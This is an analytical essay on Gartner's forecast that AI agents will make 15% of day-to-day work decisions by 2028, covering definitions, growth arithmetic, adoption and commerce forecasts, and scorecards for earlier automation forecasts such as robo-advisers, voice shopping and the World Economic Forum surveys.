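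Any method behind the 15% figure would be in the full report, which Gartner's analyst Tom Coshow published on the day of the announcement, according to AgilePoint's *Agentic AI Among Gartner® Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2025*. AgilePoint, one of several software companies that offer the report to potential customers, mentions no method in its summary. SemiWiki's *Gartner Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* (2025) doesn't mention one either, and lists the figure among the report's "strategic planning assumptions". Companies use planning assumptions to decide what to prepare for, and an analyst can make one without measuring anything.

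Gartner bases a separate annual series of predictions on observable signals and its experts' insight into how organisations are adapting, according to its *AI’s Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think*. Other firms seem to work similarly. Renee Murphy, an analyst at Gartner's rival Forrester, told Tech Monitor that analysts making predictions are "pretty much left alone" to work them out, and that Forrester reviews the accuracy of its predictions every year. An analyst who talks to hundreds of companies may well notice a change before it shows up in any survey, but readers can't tell whether the 15% came from a model, a poll or a meeting.

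The number has hardly changed since. Camunda's *Gartner® TSP 2025 Trends* quotes it from a second Gartner report, dated February 2025. Gartner (2025) repeated it on June 25, 2025, in an announcement about failing agent projects. The announcement also included a poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January, in which 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% said it had invested conservatively. The poll measured investment among people interested enough to attend, so it can't show what share of decisions agents make.

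Other companies have changed the forecast's wording. Two days after the first announcement, ITVARNews' *Gartner Unveils the Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* (2024) reported that agents could handle "up to 15%" of daily work decisions, turning a minimum into a maximum. A result of 5% would fit this version but refute the original "at least 15%". Slack's *Gartner® Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* keeps "at least" but drops "day-to-day", so strategic decisions would count too.

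### What the words could mean

"Day-to-day" presumably leaves out rare choices such as buying another company. But a choice that is routine in one workplace can be rare in another. A supermarket chain hires people every day, while a corner shop might hire someone every three years. The forecast also lacks a definition of whose work counts. Agents' share of decisions could be several times as high in large companies that buy enterprise software as it is across all workplaces, which include farms, hospitals and building sites.

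"Decisions" has no unit, and the choice of unit and weights can move a single office's share from under 10% to over 90%.

"Autonomously" could mean that nobody had to approve the decision, or that nobody really judged it. Under the first, stricter reading, an agent's proposal doesn't count if a manager clicked "approve", even if she never opened it.

The phrase "through agentic AI" also needs a definition. Gartner's *Intelligent Agents in AI Really Can Work Alone. Here’s How* says that chatbots in 2024 could not plan and act, which helps explain the 0% starting point. But it also describes agency as a spectrum, with traditional software at the low end. Meta's advertising software was already choosing which users saw an ad in 2024. If those choices count, the starting share was above zero. Excluding them requires a rule for how much planning a program must do before its choices count.

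### A starting point of zero

Growth from a base of 0% has no defined rate. Gartner probably rounded a small share down to 0%, and the growth rate depends heavily on how small that share was. The table shows three starting shares that would all round to 0%, with the steady yearly growth each would need to reach 15% in four years.

| Share in 2024 | Growth needed | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6.2-fold a year | 0.4% |
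| 0.1% | 3.5-fold a year | 1.2% |
| 0.4% | 2.5-fold a year | 2.4% |
| Exactly 0%, on a straight line | 3.75 percentage points a year | 7.5% |

A measured share of 1.2% in 2026 would be far below the straight line but exactly on one of the curves. Gartner published no path, so a measurement taken now couldn't show whether the forecast was failing unless the share was already above 15%.

The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year. If the share rose in a straight line from the end of 2024 to 15%, it would need to be 10% at the end of 2026 to meet the earlier deadline and 7.5% to meet the later one.

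### Three verdicts from one economy

Suppose a statistics office studies a representative sample of workplaces in 2028. It finds that out of every 100 day-to-day decisions, AI agents make 12 before any person sees them and propose another 30, which staff approve. Staff make the other 58 themselves.

The office could count only the 12 decisions that needed no approval. Or it could plant some flawed proposals to test how carefully staff read them. If it concluded that staff judge only half of the proposals, it would add 15 of the 30 approvals to the agents' total. A cheaper option is to skip the logs and ask managers to estimate the agents' share.

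| Rule | Agents' share | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| Count decisions that needed no approval | 12% | No |
| Also count approvals that nobody judged | 27% | Yes |
| Ask a sample of managers | 16%, with a margin of error of 3 points | Unclear, because the range is 13% to 19% |

All three rules are reasonable. Counting unjudged approvals is probably best for estimating exposure, because a rubber stamp provides little protection against a misaligned agent. A research firm would find the manager survey easiest to apply, but it may be the least accurate, because managers could underrate the agents' influence, as participants in the farm-data trial did.

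### What adoption surveys imply for the 15%

The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. This is good evidence that large firms are moving beyond trials. It doesn't show how many decisions they have handed over, since a firm could be scaling agents only in its IT help desk.

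The survey figure can at least show how much delegation the forecast would require. If 40% of firms used agents, the rest used none, and every firm made the same number of decisions, agents would have to make 37.5% of the decisions in the firms that used them to reach 15% overall:

15% / 40% = 37.5%

If agents made 15% of the decisions in those firms, the overall share would be 6%, below the straight line's 7.5% for 2026. Smaller firms may also be behind the large ones. About 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used any AI technology in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics.

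Programming is the main reason to take the forecast seriously. In the interactive Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, the agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. But programming is a small part of all work. If it accounted for 3% of an economy's day-to-day decisions and agents made 70% of those, programming would add only 2.1 percentage points to agents' share of all decisions. For the forecast to come true, agents would also have to make about 13% of the decisions in all other work.

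On this evidence, the forecast that agents will make 15% of decisions across all workplaces by 2028 looks ambitious if it counts only decisions made without human approval. It looks much more achievable if it covers only office work in large firms and includes decisions that people approve without reading.

Eight days before repeating its 15% forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted that AI agents would augment or automate 50% of business decisions by 2027. This forecast is far easier to meet because it includes augmented decisions, such as a manager setting a price after reading an agent's summary of last month's sales. It doesn't split the 50% between augmented and automated decisions, so it could come true with agents making almost none of the decisions themselves.

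### Agents as a product feature

Gartner's software forecasts are for the share of products that include agents. Its October 2024 report predicted that 33% of enterprise applications (business programs such as accounting and sales software) would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time.

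These forecasts seem to conflict. If task-specific agents count as agentic AI, both forecasts can be exactly right only if the share of applications with agents passes 33% two years early and then falls back. The two categories are hard to separate because Gartner lists task-specific agents as the second of five stages in the evolution of agentic AI.

The forecasts may differ because the October report used a stricter definition that excludes agents handling only one task. Gartner may also have become more optimistic, though it had repeated the 33% forecast as recently as June 2025. The headline of the later announcement gives 40%, but the body gives "up to 40%", which any lower figure would satisfy.

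The 40% forecast is due now. Checking it would require a list of enterprise applications and a test for whether each one contains an agent. McKinsey's figure is also 40%, but it can't be used to check the forecast because it is a share of large firms, not applications. A firm that uses 50 applications could be scaling agents through just one of them.

A lenient check would almost certainly confirm the forecast. Gartner expected most enterprise applications to have AI assistants by the end of 2025, and it distinguishes these from agents because assistants depend on human input. It calls labelling assistants as agents "agentwashing" and estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI actually sold it. If a researcher relied on the sellers' labels, assistants counted as agents could push the total past 40% even if no new agents were added.

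Even an accurate count of applications with agents would be a poor measure of delegation. An expenses program whose agent every customer has switched off would count the same as one whose agent approves 10,000 claims a day.

Gartner links the two forecasts, suggesting that agentic AI in 33% of applications will enable agents to make 15% of decisions. If people made all their work decisions through enterprise applications, spread evenly among them, agents would have to make about 45% of the decisions in the applications that had them. If those applications were popular ones that handled 80% of decisions, agents would have to make about 19%. The Stack, a technology news site, also questioned the ratio between the two numbers.

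### Cancelled projects, customer service and governments

In the announcement that repeated the 15% forecast, Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. Both forecasts could be right. A bank that starts ten projects and cancels five still has five more than before, and those five may make far more decisions than the cancelled ones did.

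McKinsey's 2026 survey gives the forecast indirect support. The share of firms reporting any impact on earnings was flat at 37%, even as more large firms scaled agents. That fits the complaint about unclear value, but it doesn't show that any firm cancelled a project. A 40% cancellation rate would also be hard to judge without knowing what share of ordinary software projects companies abandon.

One of the reasons Gartner gave is now weaker. Its analyst Anushree Verma said in June 2025 that models lacked the maturity to pursue complex business goals on their own. The Stack reported this alongside a Carnegie Mellon University test in which the best agents completed only around 30% of their tasks. Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. Cost and inadequate risk controls remain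 plausible reasons for cancelling a project, because a better model doesn't remove either.

The customer service forecast comes closer to counting delegated decisions. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2029 agentic AI would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention and cut operating costs by 30%. Companies can count issues more easily than decisions because most already keep a record of each complaint.

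However, companies choose which issues count as common and which count as resolved. Suppose 100 customers ask for refunds. An agent refunds 50, and 30 others give up after it sends them to a help page. The agent has resolved 80% of the cases if the company closes a case whenever the customer stops replying, but perhaps only 50% if the customer has to accept the answer. An independent survey of the customers would help establish how many got an answer they accepted.

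Success in customer service would also add little to the 15%. If customer service made up 5% of day-to-day work decisions and agents made 80% of them, that would contribute four percentage points.

Gartner (2026) predicted that at least 80% of governments would deploy AI agents to automate routine decision-making by 2028. Because this is a count of governments, a city whose agent schedules street light repairs would count as much as a country whose agents decide benefit claims. The forecast could come true with agents making a tiny share of government decisions. Gartner's accompanying survey of 138 people in government organisations doesn't measure progress, because the published results cover obstacles, such as old computer systems, and priorities, such as citizens' trust.

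In the same announcement, Gartner expects that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explainable AI and a human in the loop for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. This suggests less autonomy for agents. If it means a person must approve each decision in advance, those decisions won't be delegated in the usual sense. But Gartner describes people keeping authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, which would leave the ordinary cases to the agents.

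A newer forecast does concern authority directly. Gartner (2026) predicted in April that over half of enterprises would stop paying for assistive AI, such as copilots, by 2028 and would favour platforms that commit to results. It said the distinguishing feature of the new systems is delegated authority to trigger actions across a company's software. The spending prediction is unusually easy to test because a company either pays for assistive AI or doesn't. It is also demanding, because a company that bought an agent platform but kept its copilots would count against it.

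### Forecasts of the money agents will handle

Several firms have forecast how much spending will go through AI agents. Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* and the consultancy Bain cover US online shopping, McKinsey's *The agentic commerce opportunity* covers consumer retail in the US and worldwide, and Gartner (2025) covers business-to-business (B2B) purchases.

| Forecaster | Amount | Market | What counts |
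|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $190 billion to $385 billion by 2030 | US online shopping | Spending by "agentic shoppers" |
| Bain | $300 billion to $500 billion by 2030 | US online shopping | Purchases that agents initiate, influence or complete |
| McKinsey | $900 billion to $1 trillion by 2030 | US consumer retail, goods only | Revenue that agents "orchestrate" |
| McKinsey | $3 trillion to $5 trillion by 2030 | Worldwide consumer retail, goods only | The same |
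| Gartner | Over $15 trillion by 2028 | B2B purchases | Spending through "AI agent exchanges" |

Morgan Stanley and Bain expect a similar total for US online shopping, so their forecasts differ almost entirely in the agents' share, which depends on how each firm defines it. Morgan Stanley considers a 10% share likely. If that share corresponds to its lower figure of $190 billion, the whole market would be $1.9 trillion. Bain's range of $300 billion to $500 billion is 15% to 25% of $2 trillion.

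Bain excludes shopping in which people use AI only for search or discovery, but includes purchases that an agent influenced. The two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a shop agent's answer to a question about sizes could count as either.

An analyst who defined influence broadly could already call Bain's forecast for 2030 correct. Salesforce's figures put AI's influence at 20% of online orders in Cyber Week 2025 and 23% in the 2026 holiday period, both within Bain's range of 15% to 25%. However, Salesforce's figures cover the whole world and count product recommendations, so they aren't directly comparable with Bain's.

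McKinsey's US figure would equal about half of a $2 trillion online market, but it may include sales outside that market. McKinsey describes it as part of consumer retail, which also includes sales in physical shops, so a sofa that an agent finds and reserves at a local store could count. McKinsey bases the range on moderate assumptions about how quickly merchants prepare for agents, and presents it as an opportunity rather than a prediction.

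The word "orchestrate" covers more than delegated purchases. In McKinsey's main example, an agent helps a family move house and buys new furniture only after the family approves it. A later McKinsey article on the automation curve in agentic commerce says agents could "mediate" the $3 trillion to $5 trillion, a term at least as broad. Readers can't tell from either word how much money agents would spend on their own authority.

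McKinsey argues that growth will be rapid because agents can use the websites and payment systems people already use, and because nearly 5.6 billion people were online in 2025, compared with 100 million in 1999, when online shopping was new. These are good reasons to expect faster adoption than in the early days of e-commerce, but they don't explain why people would trust an agent to pay. McKinsey also cites purchases inside ChatGPT as a sign of progress, but OpenAI moved away from its own checkout in March 2026.

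Delegated purchases still appear to be rare. Only about 8% of shoppers in Salesforce's survey had ever let an agent buy something. If those people were average spenders and handed over a tenth of their online shopping, agents would account for 0.8% of online spending. Reaching the 10% that Morgan Stanley considers likely would take about a 12-fold increase. That is possible by 2030, but only if more people use agents, because even if the same 8% of shoppers handed over all their online shopping, agents would account for only 8% of online spending.

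News reports can make the forecasts look bolder by quoting the top of a range. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that agentic shoppers could drive "up to $385 billion" in US online sales, the top of Morgan Stanley's range and about twice the bottom.

Gartner's $15 trillion figure is compatible with McKinsey's worldwide figure because McKinsey excludes purchases between businesses. Gartner's claim that agents will intermediate 90% of B2B buying by 2028 is hard to interpret because the firm doesn't define "intermediate". The term certainly covers an agent that negotiates and signs a contract, but it might also cover one that only compiles a list of suppliers.

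The 90% forecast should also be consistent with the forecast that agents will make at least 15% of work decisions in the same year. Both could be true if people still choose the supplier in most purchases, or if purchasing is a small part of all decisions. But Gartner also describes procurement shifting to autonomous transactions between machines. If 90% of purchases worked that way, buying departments would have delegated almost all their purchasing within about three years of the forecast.

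Gartner expects 20% of monetary transactions to be programmable by 2030, meaning they can carry conditions and give agents "economic agency". That share would include purchases in which a person chose the goods and agreed the price, if the bank releases the payment automatically when the parcel arrives. AI customers will also replace 20% of interactions at digital storefronts by 2028, according to a forecast in AgilePoint's summary of the October 2024 report. An agent can open hundreds of pages to buy one camera, so agents could account for a fifth of interactions while making far fewer than a fifth of purchases.

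### Forecasts that can be scored

A forecast is easier to learn from if it gives a probability and a rule for deciding the result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, gives both in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its rule is that most members of the panel must agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, put the first general AI system in October 2032.

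These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. A company could own a system that meets the definition and still require a person to approve every payment, or it could give a much weaker system a company credit card. So these forecasts can't replace a forecast of delegation, but they show how someone could write one.

With a probability, a common way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

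score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 20% gets 0.04 and one who said 70% gets 0.49. Gartner's forecast, read as a 100% chance, would in that case get 1, the worst possible score. Its analysts presumably aren't that certain, but they gave no probability, so the score can't reflect their doubts.

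The 15% forecast could be scored if it were reworded as, for example, "In a random sample of 2,000 US office workplaces, during one week in November 2028, AI agents will complete at least 15% of purchases, refunds and schedule changes before any person opens the record," and given a probability, such as 35%. This version has a unit, a denominator, a date and a test that could be checked against software records.

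This question would still miss managers who open a record and approve it without reading it, and it leaves out most kinds of work. A forecaster could cover more of them by asking similar questions about hiring, code and customer complaints. The answers wouldn't add up to a single percentage for all decisions, but each could be checked against what happened.

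## How earlier automation forecasts turned out

Gartner's forecast that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions isn't due until 2028, but deadlines have passed for several similar forecasts from the 2010s. Scoring each of them takes the same five things:

- the exact wording, because later retellings often change it
- the due date
- an outcome that somebody measured, ideally someone other than the forecaster
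- the result, meaning how far the outcome was from the forecast
- the reason for the error

Often there is no measured outcome to compare a forecast with. The forecast can sometimes still be scored, if other figures show that the true number must have been far from it. A vaguely worded forecast can be scored twice, once on a strict reading and once on a generous one. Knowing why a forecast was wrong is the most useful part for judging newer ones. Usually the forecaster misjudged either what the technology could do (capability) or how much people would use it (adoption).

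### Agents outside human control, and robo-bosses

The closest precedent for the 15% forecast also came from Gartner. In October 2015, Gartner (2015) predicted that by 2020 "autonomous software agents outside of human control" would participate in 5% of all economic transactions. It also predicted that a "robo-boss" would supervise more than 3 million workers worldwide by 2018. The announcement gives no method or data source for either number.

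Nobody counts all economic transactions, which include wage payments, share trades and cash sales at market stalls. "Participate in" is also broad, since a program that only checks a card payment for fraud arguably participates in the transaction.

Gartner defined "outside of human control" very strictly. It said the algorithms in use in 2015 were automated but not fully autonomous, because people controlled the corporate, legal and financial systems around them. It predicted that the new agents would hold value themselves and that developers would release some of them to run independently on blockchains.

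The forecast can be judged on this strict reading without a full count. The nearest thing to such an agent in 2020 was probably a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs by itself and that even its author may be unable to change. Ethereum, the main blockchain for these programs, handled roughly a million transactions a day that year. Visa reported 140.8 billion transactions in its 2020 annual report, or about 386 million a day. Even if every Ethereum transaction had involved an autonomous agent, the total would have been about 0.3% of Visa's alone, so the forecast was wrong by a wide margin.

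Gartner's own 15% forecast for decisions starts from 0% in 2024. Decisions and transactions are different units, but that baseline also makes it unlikely that independent agents took part in 5% of transactions in 2020.

Gartner's robo-boss forecast looks much better. It described software that makes decisions previously only human managers could make, and that monitors workers through their output and customers' evaluations. That fairly describes Uber's app, which offers drivers trips, sets fares and collects passengers' ratings. Uber's 2019 stock-market filing counted 3.9 million drivers in the last quarter of 2018, so Uber alone would have been enough to make the forecast come true.

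A stricter scorer could object that Uber doesn't consider itself the drivers' employer and that drivers can turn down jobs. If only employees with a software supervisor count, there is no published total to check the forecast against. Gartner could have avoided this problem by giving an example of a robo-boss.

The vagueness matters because Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Predictions for 2015 and Beyond* advised IT leaders to use its predictions as planning assumptions for their strategies.

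### The World Economic Forum's moving frontier

The World Economic Forum has repeatedly asked large employers how much of their work is done by machines. These surveys are unusually useful because the Forum published a current figure and a forecast together, then asked again a few years later.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast | Expected rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 | 3.25 points |
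| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 | 2.8 points |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 | 2 points |

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs 2018* (2018) made the first forecast, which was that machines' share of task hours in 12 industries would rise from 29% to 42%. The nearest later figure is 34%, from a 2022 and 2023 survey reported in the 2023 edition. The forecast was therefore about eight points too high, as machines' share had risen by five points instead of 13.

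The second forecast was on track to miss by more. It predicted a rise from 33% in 2020 to 47% in 2025, which on a straight line would have meant 41.4% in 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) found that employers reported only 34% and had lowered their expectation to 42% by 2027. Employers in the 2018 edition had expected to reach 42% by 2022.

The World Economic Forum's *Machines will do more tasks than humans by 2025* (2018) predicted that machines would perform more than half of current workplace tasks by 2025. In its 2020 edition, the Forum said this finding still held because people and machines would be at parity by then, but its new forecast was 47%, down from more than half.

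Overoptimistic plans probably contributed to the misses. The 2020 forecast came from senior executives' estimates and planning, and executives may know what they intend to automate but not how long it will take. A company might buy software to process invoices in 2020 and still have clerks correcting its errors in 2023.

But the outcome is also an average of employers' estimates, not a measurement of work. A different set of companies may answer each time, so a one-point change could easily be noise. In the wording reproduced with the 2023 results, the World Economic Forum asked what proportion of time on a task "cannot be automated" and is therefore spent by human workers. This question has no right answer for an employer whose clerks still do a task that software could do. The employer may answer based on what could be automated, which measures capability, or on what its staff still do,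 which measures adoption.

Employers also based their forecasts on the tasks that existed at the time. A company that fully automates a task may stop thinking of it as a task, just as few offices would now list routing telephone calls among their work. Later surveys could therefore miss some of the automation that employers had predicted.

The *Future of Jobs Report 2025* doesn't show whether machines reached the forecast 47% of tasks, because the Forum changed the categories. Earlier editions divided all tasks between people and machines, while the 2025 edition added a category for tasks the two do together. Employers said that people did 47% of tasks mainly on their own (the match with the forecast is a coincidence), technology mainly did 22%, and the two did 30% together.

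Machines' share in 2025 could therefore be anywhere from 22%, if none of the combined work counts as theirs, to 52% if all of it does. The forecast would be right if machines did about 83% of the combined work:

(47 − 22) / 30 = 83%

Splitting the combined work in half gives 37%, which would be a ten-point miss, but an even split is arbitrary. The new categories can also change the reported share even if the work itself stays the same. If software did 40% of the work in every task, the machّine share under the old question should be 40%. Under the new categories, employers could reasonably describe every task as a combination, and the share done mainly by technology would be zero.

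### Money handed to robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is a service that invests a customer's savings automatically. The customer typically answers questions about age, goals and risk, and the software picks the funds and rebalances them without asking again. Robo-advisers are a good comparison for forecasts of what AI agents will spend because they make delegated decisions about large amounts of money.

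In June 2015 the consultancy A.T. Kearney predicted that robo-advisers would manage 5.6% of investable assets by 2020, up from 0.5%, according to InvestmentNews' *Most investors likely to use robo-advice* (2015). That would be $2.2 trillion in the United States. A chart in KPMG's *Robo advisors* (2016) shows the forecast by year, including $0.3 trillion in 2016, $0.9 trillion in 2018 and $1.5 trillion in 2019. Because it had yearly figures, this forecast could be checked before 2020, unlike the 15% forecast.

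Aite Group's *U.S. Digital Investment Management Market Monitor* (2021) put the assets that US consumers held directly with digital investment services at $460 billion in 2020, about a fifth of the forecast.

Other counts differ a lot. In February 2020, The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* reported a total of just over a tenth of the $2.2 trillion. Aite's growth rate implies about $351 billion at the end of 2019, while InvestmentNews carried an estimate of $631 billion for the same date from the research firm Backend Benchmarking. The counts probably differ partly because they treat services that also employ people differently. Vanguard's service, the largest in InvestmentNews' *Top 5 largest robo-advisers by AUM*, combined software with human advisers and had $212 billion at the end of 2020. Even the highest count is less than half of the $1.5 trillion that A.T. Kearney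 expected for 2019.

Part of the growth came from rising share prices rather than new delegation. Aite reported that assets grew 31% in 2020, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, rose 16%. If customers' portfolios had risen as much as the index, price increases would have accounted for about half of the growth.

A.T. Kearney surveyed 4,000 consumers with money to invest. Only 20% had heard of robo-advisers, and 4% said they were extremely likely to use one. Another 10% were very likely, 19% likely and 36% somewhat likely. These four groups add up to 69%, but moving your savings to an unfamiliar company takes more effort and nerve than telling a survey you are "somewhat likely" to do it. Matthias Memminger, a partner at Bain, told The Globe and Mail that few people were willing to make the "leap of faith" of trusting an algorithm. The newspaper also noted that the young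 people these services were aimed at didn't have much money to invest.

The software itself worked in 2015, so the forecast was mostly wrong about adoption. It was also only one of several.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI Intelligence | About $8 trillion by 2020 | World | Far too high |
| A.T. Kearney | $2.2 trillion by 2020 | US | Nearly five times too high |
| Cerulli | $489 billion by 2020 | Probably US | 6% above Aite's count |
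| MyPrivateBanking | $255 billion within five years of early 2015 | World | Too low |

The highest forecast of the assets robo-advisers would manage was more than 30 times the lowest. BI Intelligence made the highest, $8 trillion, by assuming that robo-advisers would manage about 10% of the world's professionally managed assets (Kocianski, *The Robo-Advising Report*). The world total is less well measured than the US total, but US services held only about 6% of the predicted amount, so services in other countries would have needed to hold more than $7 trillion for the forecast to be right. The lowest forecast appears in CFA Institute Magazine's *The Algorithm Who Advised Me* (2015), and US services alone had passed it by the end of 2019.

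Cerulli, a research firm that follows asset managers, predicted growth of about 2,500%, and its forecast was surprisingly close, though it would be too low if measured against Backend Benchmarking's count. In InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015), its associate director Tom O'Shea expected large established investment firms to drive most of the growth, and Vanguard and Schwab did become the leaders. Cerulli may have done better because it considered who already had customers' money, but it may also have been lucky.

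### Voice shopping

Voice shopping means buying through an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, usually on a smart speaker. In early 2018 the consultancy OC&C predicted that US voice shopping would grow from $1.8 billion in 2017 to $40 billion by the end of 2022, according to *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S.* (2018). OC&C expected the share of households with a smart speaker to rise from 13% to 55%.

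The scope of OC&C's voice shopping forecast changed as it spread. OC&C's *Voice shopping in the UK to be worth £3.5bn by 2022* (2018) forecast the UK separately, but Fox Business' *Voice shopping sales to reach $40B by 2022* (2018) reported more than $40 billion for the US and UK together.

More speakers would not have been enough to produce $40 billion. OC&C reported that 36% of owners used their speakers for shopping and that voice shoppers in the US spent $300 a year. With roughly 126 million US households, those numbers reproduce the starting figure:

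126 million × 13% × 36% × $300 = about $1.8 billion

If 55% of households had owned a speaker and all of them had shopped by voice, spending $300 a year each, sales would have been about $21 billion. To meet the forecast, each of those households would have had to spend nearly twice as much.

There seems to be no measured total for 2022, but estimates from around that time are far too low for OC&C's forecast to be right. Juniper Research's *Voice Assistant Transaction Values to Grow by Over 320% by 2023* put purchases through voice assistants at $4.6 billion in 2021, apparently worldwide, and predicted $19.4 billion for 2023. At a steady growth rate between those years, the 2022 figure would be about $9.4 billion, less than a quarter of OC&C's forecast for the US alone. Juniper's forecast for 2023 may also have been too high.

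Smart speaker ownership also fell short. The market research firm eMarketer reported that 35% of people aged 12 and over in the US owned one in January 2022, up only two percentage points in a year. eMarketer's *Conversational AI use expands, presents opportunities* estimated that about a quarter of smart speaker users bought anything through the device in 2021. One reason it gave was that products are hard to discover by ear alone.

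Juniper pointed to the missing screen too. It expected people to explore a product by voice and then finish the purchase on a device with a display. This was mainly an adoption error, since the speakers could take orders well, but the lack of a screen also made them worse tools for buying products such as shoes.

The starting point was also doubtful, because estimates of how many people already shopped by voice differed widely. OC&C surveyed 1,500 smart speaker owners, and 44% of the British owners said they had bought something with the device in the past year. US surveys by Edison Research and NPR and by the news site Voicebot found 22% and 23%. TechRadar's *Do you use Amazon Alexa to buy stuff* describes a report in The Information, based on two people briefed on Amazon's internal figures. According to that report, about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice by that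 point in 2018, and about 90% of those buyers never tried it again.

If 2% of owners had shopped by voice in 2017 instead of 36%, at the same $300 each, the market would have been worth $100 million rather than $1.8 billion. The $100 million figure is probably too low, since RetailDetail reports an eMarketer estimate of $2.1 billion for 2018, under half a percent of US e-commerce. Still, estimates of current spending that differ 18-fold are a poor basis for a five-year forecast. Forecasts of spending by AI agents have a similar weakness, because published figures for what agents spend now differ even more.

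eMarketer had also been too optimistic, and it corrected itself as it went along. In eMarketer's *Purchases Via Smart Speakers Are Not Taking Off*, it lowered its forecast of smart speaker buyers to 21.6 million by the end of 2020. Revising a forecast is sensible, but a scorer who looked only at the last revision would give a forecaster credit for noticing a miss just before the deadline.

### The 47% of jobs at high risk

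*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, is the best-known automation forecast. It estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps over the next decade or two. Many people misread this as a prediction that almost half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne first judged, with help from machine learning researchers, whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine job characteristics from O\*NET that are hard to automate, including originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The model estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and they classed those above 70% as "high risk".

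Frey and Osborne's 47% was an estimate of the share of jobs that could be automated. They said explicitly that they weren't trying to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Employment figures therefore can't prove the estimate right or wrong, since a company may keep paying people for work that software could do. The first decade of their "decade or two" ended in 2023, and the second ends in 2033.

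*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), an OECD paper by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, compared employment growth in occupations rated at high and low risk of automation. Across 21 countries, employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk jobs from 2012 to 2019. But countries that had faced more automation risk in 2012 had higher employment growth afterwards.

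Employment in the riskier occupations still grew, but more slowly. Georgieff and Milanez used a later OECD risk measure that accounts for differences between jobs with the same title and rates far fewer of them as high risk, so their result does not directly test the 47% figure. Slower growth could also have other causes, such as companies moving work abroad. The result suggests that such ratings can help rank occupations, but not that they can predict how many jobs will be lost.

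The ranking may have become less accurate. Frey and Osborne's model treated originality and persuasion as obstacles to automation, and language models have since become good at writing and arguing. Employers' expectations also shifted. The 2023 edition of the World Economic Forum's report showed that they expected less automation of physical work than before, and more of reasoning, communicating and coordinating.

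### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of what AI models can do have often been wrong in the other direction. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict four benchmark results. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

The forecasters' median prediction for the best score by June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual figure was 50.3% (Steinhardt, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, 2022). They had expected scores to reach about that level in 2025. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the outcome was 67.5%. But results on another benchmark, which tested how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, were worse than they expected.

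Anyone can look up these results, so the forecasts are much easier to score than Gartner's.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with a similar result. Participants estimated when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students. The median answer was 2035 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 2030 among AI experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

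These forecasts don't show that people always underestimate AI. Benchmarks tend to cover tasks with easily checked answers, and developers work hard to improve their scores on them. A forecast about a robot that can clean any kitchen might well have been too optimistic. Forecasters have also underestimated things other than capability. MyPrivateBanking's robo-adviser forecast was too low, and by one of Cloudflare's measures, bots overtook people on the web long before its chief executive expected.

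### Capability, adoption and memorable failures

Sorting the forecasts by the type of error gives a more useful record than a simple count of hits and misses.

| Forecast | Outcome | Result | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: uncontrolled agents in 5% of transactions by 2020 | Not measured, but far lower on the strict reading | Too high | Capability and adoption |
| Gartner: robo-boss for over 3 million workers by 2018 | Not measured, but Uber alone had 3.9 million drivers | Right on a generous reading | None, or an unclear definition |
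| World Economic Forum: machines do 42% of task hours by 2022 | About 34% | Too high | Adoption |
| World Economic Forum: 47% by 2025 | 22% to 52% under new categories | Can't be scored | Adoption, judging by the 2023 reading |
| A.T. Kearney: $2.2 trillion with US robo-advisers by 2020 | $460 billion | Too high | Adoption |
| OC&C: $40 billion of US voice shopping by 2022 | Probably under $10 billion | Too high | Mostly adoption |
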